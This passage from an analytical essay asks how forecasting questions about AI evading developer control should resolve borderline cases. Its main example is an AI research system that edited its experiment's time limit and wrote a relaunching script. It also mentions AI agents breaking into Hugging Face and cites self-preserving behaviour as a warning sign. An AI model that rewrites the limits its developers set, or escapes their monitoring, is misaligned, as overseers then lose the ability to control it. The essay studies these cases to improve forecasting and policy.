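The remaining part requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. The behaviour must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

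The exception for evaluations does not apply to the edit, because nobody designed the run to provoke it. The exception would cover a scenario built to tempt a model into deceiving its developer, but probably not the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI was measuring hacking skill.

The edit does not meet the other conditions. The model set out its plan in text that the developers could read, so it used no deception, and training a small network for a few more hours does not make a catastrophe more likely. The clause also covers only controls set by the "frontier developer", meaning whoever trained the model. Sakana AI set the time limit, but it was using other companies' models. The law's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its developer "or user", but this clause does not include users. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations,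 and the models available to Sakana AI in mid-2024 probably used fewer.

A question that relied on California's incident reports would also have a practical problem, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. A resolver might learn how many incidents the office had reviewed without being able to check whether any resembled Sakana's.

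In the European Union, the main document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter matters only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits the term "serious incident" to events that lead to:

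- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules. They must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. ALLAI's (2025) analysis of the code notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough when critical infrastructure is disrupted. This lower standard of proof applies to the cause, so it would not help to classify an event in which nobody has reported any harm.

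If the code had existed in 2024, Sakana AI would have had no duty to report under it, because it was using other companies' models. But signatories must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give downstream developers a way to report them. The company whose model wrote the edit might have seen the headlines and had to check them, but it would have found no serious incident to report.

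The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published three months before the episode, defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm (the research blog beSpacific reproduces the definition). The harms covered are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition applies regardless of whether the system acted on its own, whether anyone had forbidden the action or whether it happened during a test. The time-limit edit does not meet this definition because it did no known harm.

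The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for potential dangers. This is the most natural official category for the episode, but how well it fits depends on what a resolver counts as the event. Extending one experiment from two hours to four is hardly dangerous. Letting a model write and run code with very little sandboxing is a more plausible hazard, and the relaunching script gives some idea of what could go wrong. The OECD lets governments decide which hazards to address, so a forecasting question that used the term would still need its own threshold.

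### How much the resolver can matter

A simple formula separates what forecasters believe about AI from what they believe about the resolver. Suppose a question is about whether an AI system will act against its developers' wishes outside a test before a certain date. Then

P(Yes) = c + b × q

where c is the chance of a clear case that any resolver would count, b is the chance that only borderline cases occur, and q is the chance that the resolver counts them. All the numbers here are invented. If c = 0.03, b = 0.60 and q = 0.30, the chance of Yes is 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21. Six-sevenths of that comes from cases in which the resolver could have ruled either way.

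The forecasters behind a 21% forecast put the chance of a clear case at only 3%, but a reader might think they expect serious trouble. People who agree completely about AI could also give very different answers. With the same values of c and b, a forecaster should answer 0.09 if they expect a strict resolver (q = 0.10) and 0.51 if they expect a lenient one (q = 0.80).

The ruling affects each forecaster's Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower scores are better.

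| Forecast | Score if the resolver rules Yes | Score if the resolver rules No |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 0.21 | 0.6241 | 0.0441 |
| 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

Suppose a borderline case like the Sakana edit occurs and nothing clearer does. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.05 may have expected exactly this, and also expected the resolver to decide it didn't count. If the resolver rules Yes, that forecaster gets a very poor score for misjudging the resolver. A forecaster who gave 0.90 gets a nearly perfect score, even if they had expected an escape that never happened.

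In this example, a forecast of 0.90 is too high however the resolver treats borderline cases, because counting all of them would raise the chance of Yes only to 0.63. Someone who forecasts 0.90 must therefore think that borderline cases are more common than the example assumes. If the question resolved Yes, that single result would not show that the forecast was too high.

Borderline cases are a further problem for questions that run for many years, because one qualifying case is enough to resolve them. If each borderline case had an independent 30% chance of counting, the chance that at least one counted would be 51% after two cases and 83% after five. In practice, one resolver's rulings are not independent, because someone who has rejected one timeout edit will probably reject the next. The chance would still rise somewhat with more cases if they differed or someone else took over the question.

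These disputes may be more common in AI than in other subjects. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, estimated that fewer than 5% of markets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site, are contentious. He thought the AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus were "a lot worse". This was a guess, but the contradictions in the criteria above make it believable.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) suggested a "resolution council" to make subjective rulings on questions that could not otherwise be resolved. A council would not remove q from the formula, since its members would still have to interpret the wording. But forecasters could probably predict a council's rulings more easily than one stranger's, especially if the council published rulings on a few invented cases before forecasting began. The Sakana edit would be a good test case.

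### If the headline changes

Many questions depend on what credible sources report, so a correction can change the evidence after a resolver has used it. Ars Technica originally wrote that Sakana AI's system was "modifying its own code", in an article that the website CCStartup reposted in August 2024. Ars Technica later revised the headline and that sentence, which now describes the system as "attempting to modify its own experiment code". The original wording supports a Yes on a question about self-modification, while the revised wording mostly supports a No, though it keeps the word "own".

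In the invented example, a resolver who had seen only the original might count the case with probability 0.60, and one who had seen only the revision with probability 0.10. The chance of Yes would then be 0.39 or 0.09, depending on when the resolver looked, even though the AI Scientist would have done the same thing.

If a question only requires that an AI "be reported to have" done something, a mistaken report arguably still counts, because the outlet did publish it. The restricted-access question is less vulnerable to mistaken reports because its news coverage must cite an official body. The shutdown question is also less vulnerable because its author wanted strong evidence or wide acceptance among experts.

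Press reports could also lead a resolver to exclude the episode for the wrong reason. A resolver who relied on the later articles that mentioned security tests might have excluded it as a staged test.

Waiting a few weeks before resolving would help only if the resolver went back to the original article, because copies elsewhere kept the old headline. Requiring the resolver to check the developer's own account, when there is one, would be safer. Here, the paper and the screenshots both pointed to the experiment file and were public before most of the press coverage.

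### Whether borderline cases should count

The best reason to count such cases is that they may show, before the stakes are high, how AI systems will behave. Mowshowitz, in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, described a system that "tried to rewrite its code to get around resource restrictions". If that is right, it would be strange for a question about loss of control to ignore the behaviour until it hurt someone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists unauthorized resource acquisition and self-preserving behaviour among its warning indicators. Excluding early cases can also leave a misleading record. The 2024 questions on unauthorized access, shutdown and malware all resolved No, and someone reading those results would not learn that an AI system had tried to raise its own experiment's time limit.

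But a question about evading developers' control is normally about whether a model will get around a limit it knows it should respect, and the edit is only a weak early sign of that. If the edit counted, the question would resolve Yes because of behaviour that could have been due to a missing line in a prompt.

Resolving a question as Yes also usually closes it. If a question about AI systems evading control had resolved Yes on the Sakana edit in August 2024, it would already have been closed when agents broke into Hugging Face almost two years later, so it would have counted the trivial case but not the serious one. This seems a stronger objection than the lack of harm, because it applies even for people who want forecasting questions to provide early warning.

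The case for excluding the edit is that forecasters gave probabilities for the event the question described. Someone who put a 5% chance on an AI breaking into another computer should not lose because a model edited its own time limit. Exclusion gives the right result for every access and escape question here. It works less well when the criteria require very high levels of harm. A $100 million threshold would exclude the Sakana edit, but it could also exclude a real breach of another company's servers if nobody could estimate the cost of the damage.

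It would be better to write two separate questions, much as the OECD separates incidents from hazards. One could be about a breach of an outside system. The other could be about how many documented cases there will be, by a certain date, of a model changing a limit set by its developers, excluding staged tests. The time-limit edit would count as one case but would not resolve the question. The writer would still have to specify whether a case counts only if the model had been told about the limit, and whether attempts that had no effect count.

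A narrower approach is to ask about a single fact in a known case. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026) is about whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident took any of OpenAI's model weights, and its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. A resolver has to decide what counts as confirmation but does not have to classify the incident. A similar question about Sakana would be whether the company will publish a log showing that an experiment ran for more than 7,200 seconds after the edit. That would be easy to resolve, but forecasters would learn almost nothing from the answer about how other systems behave.
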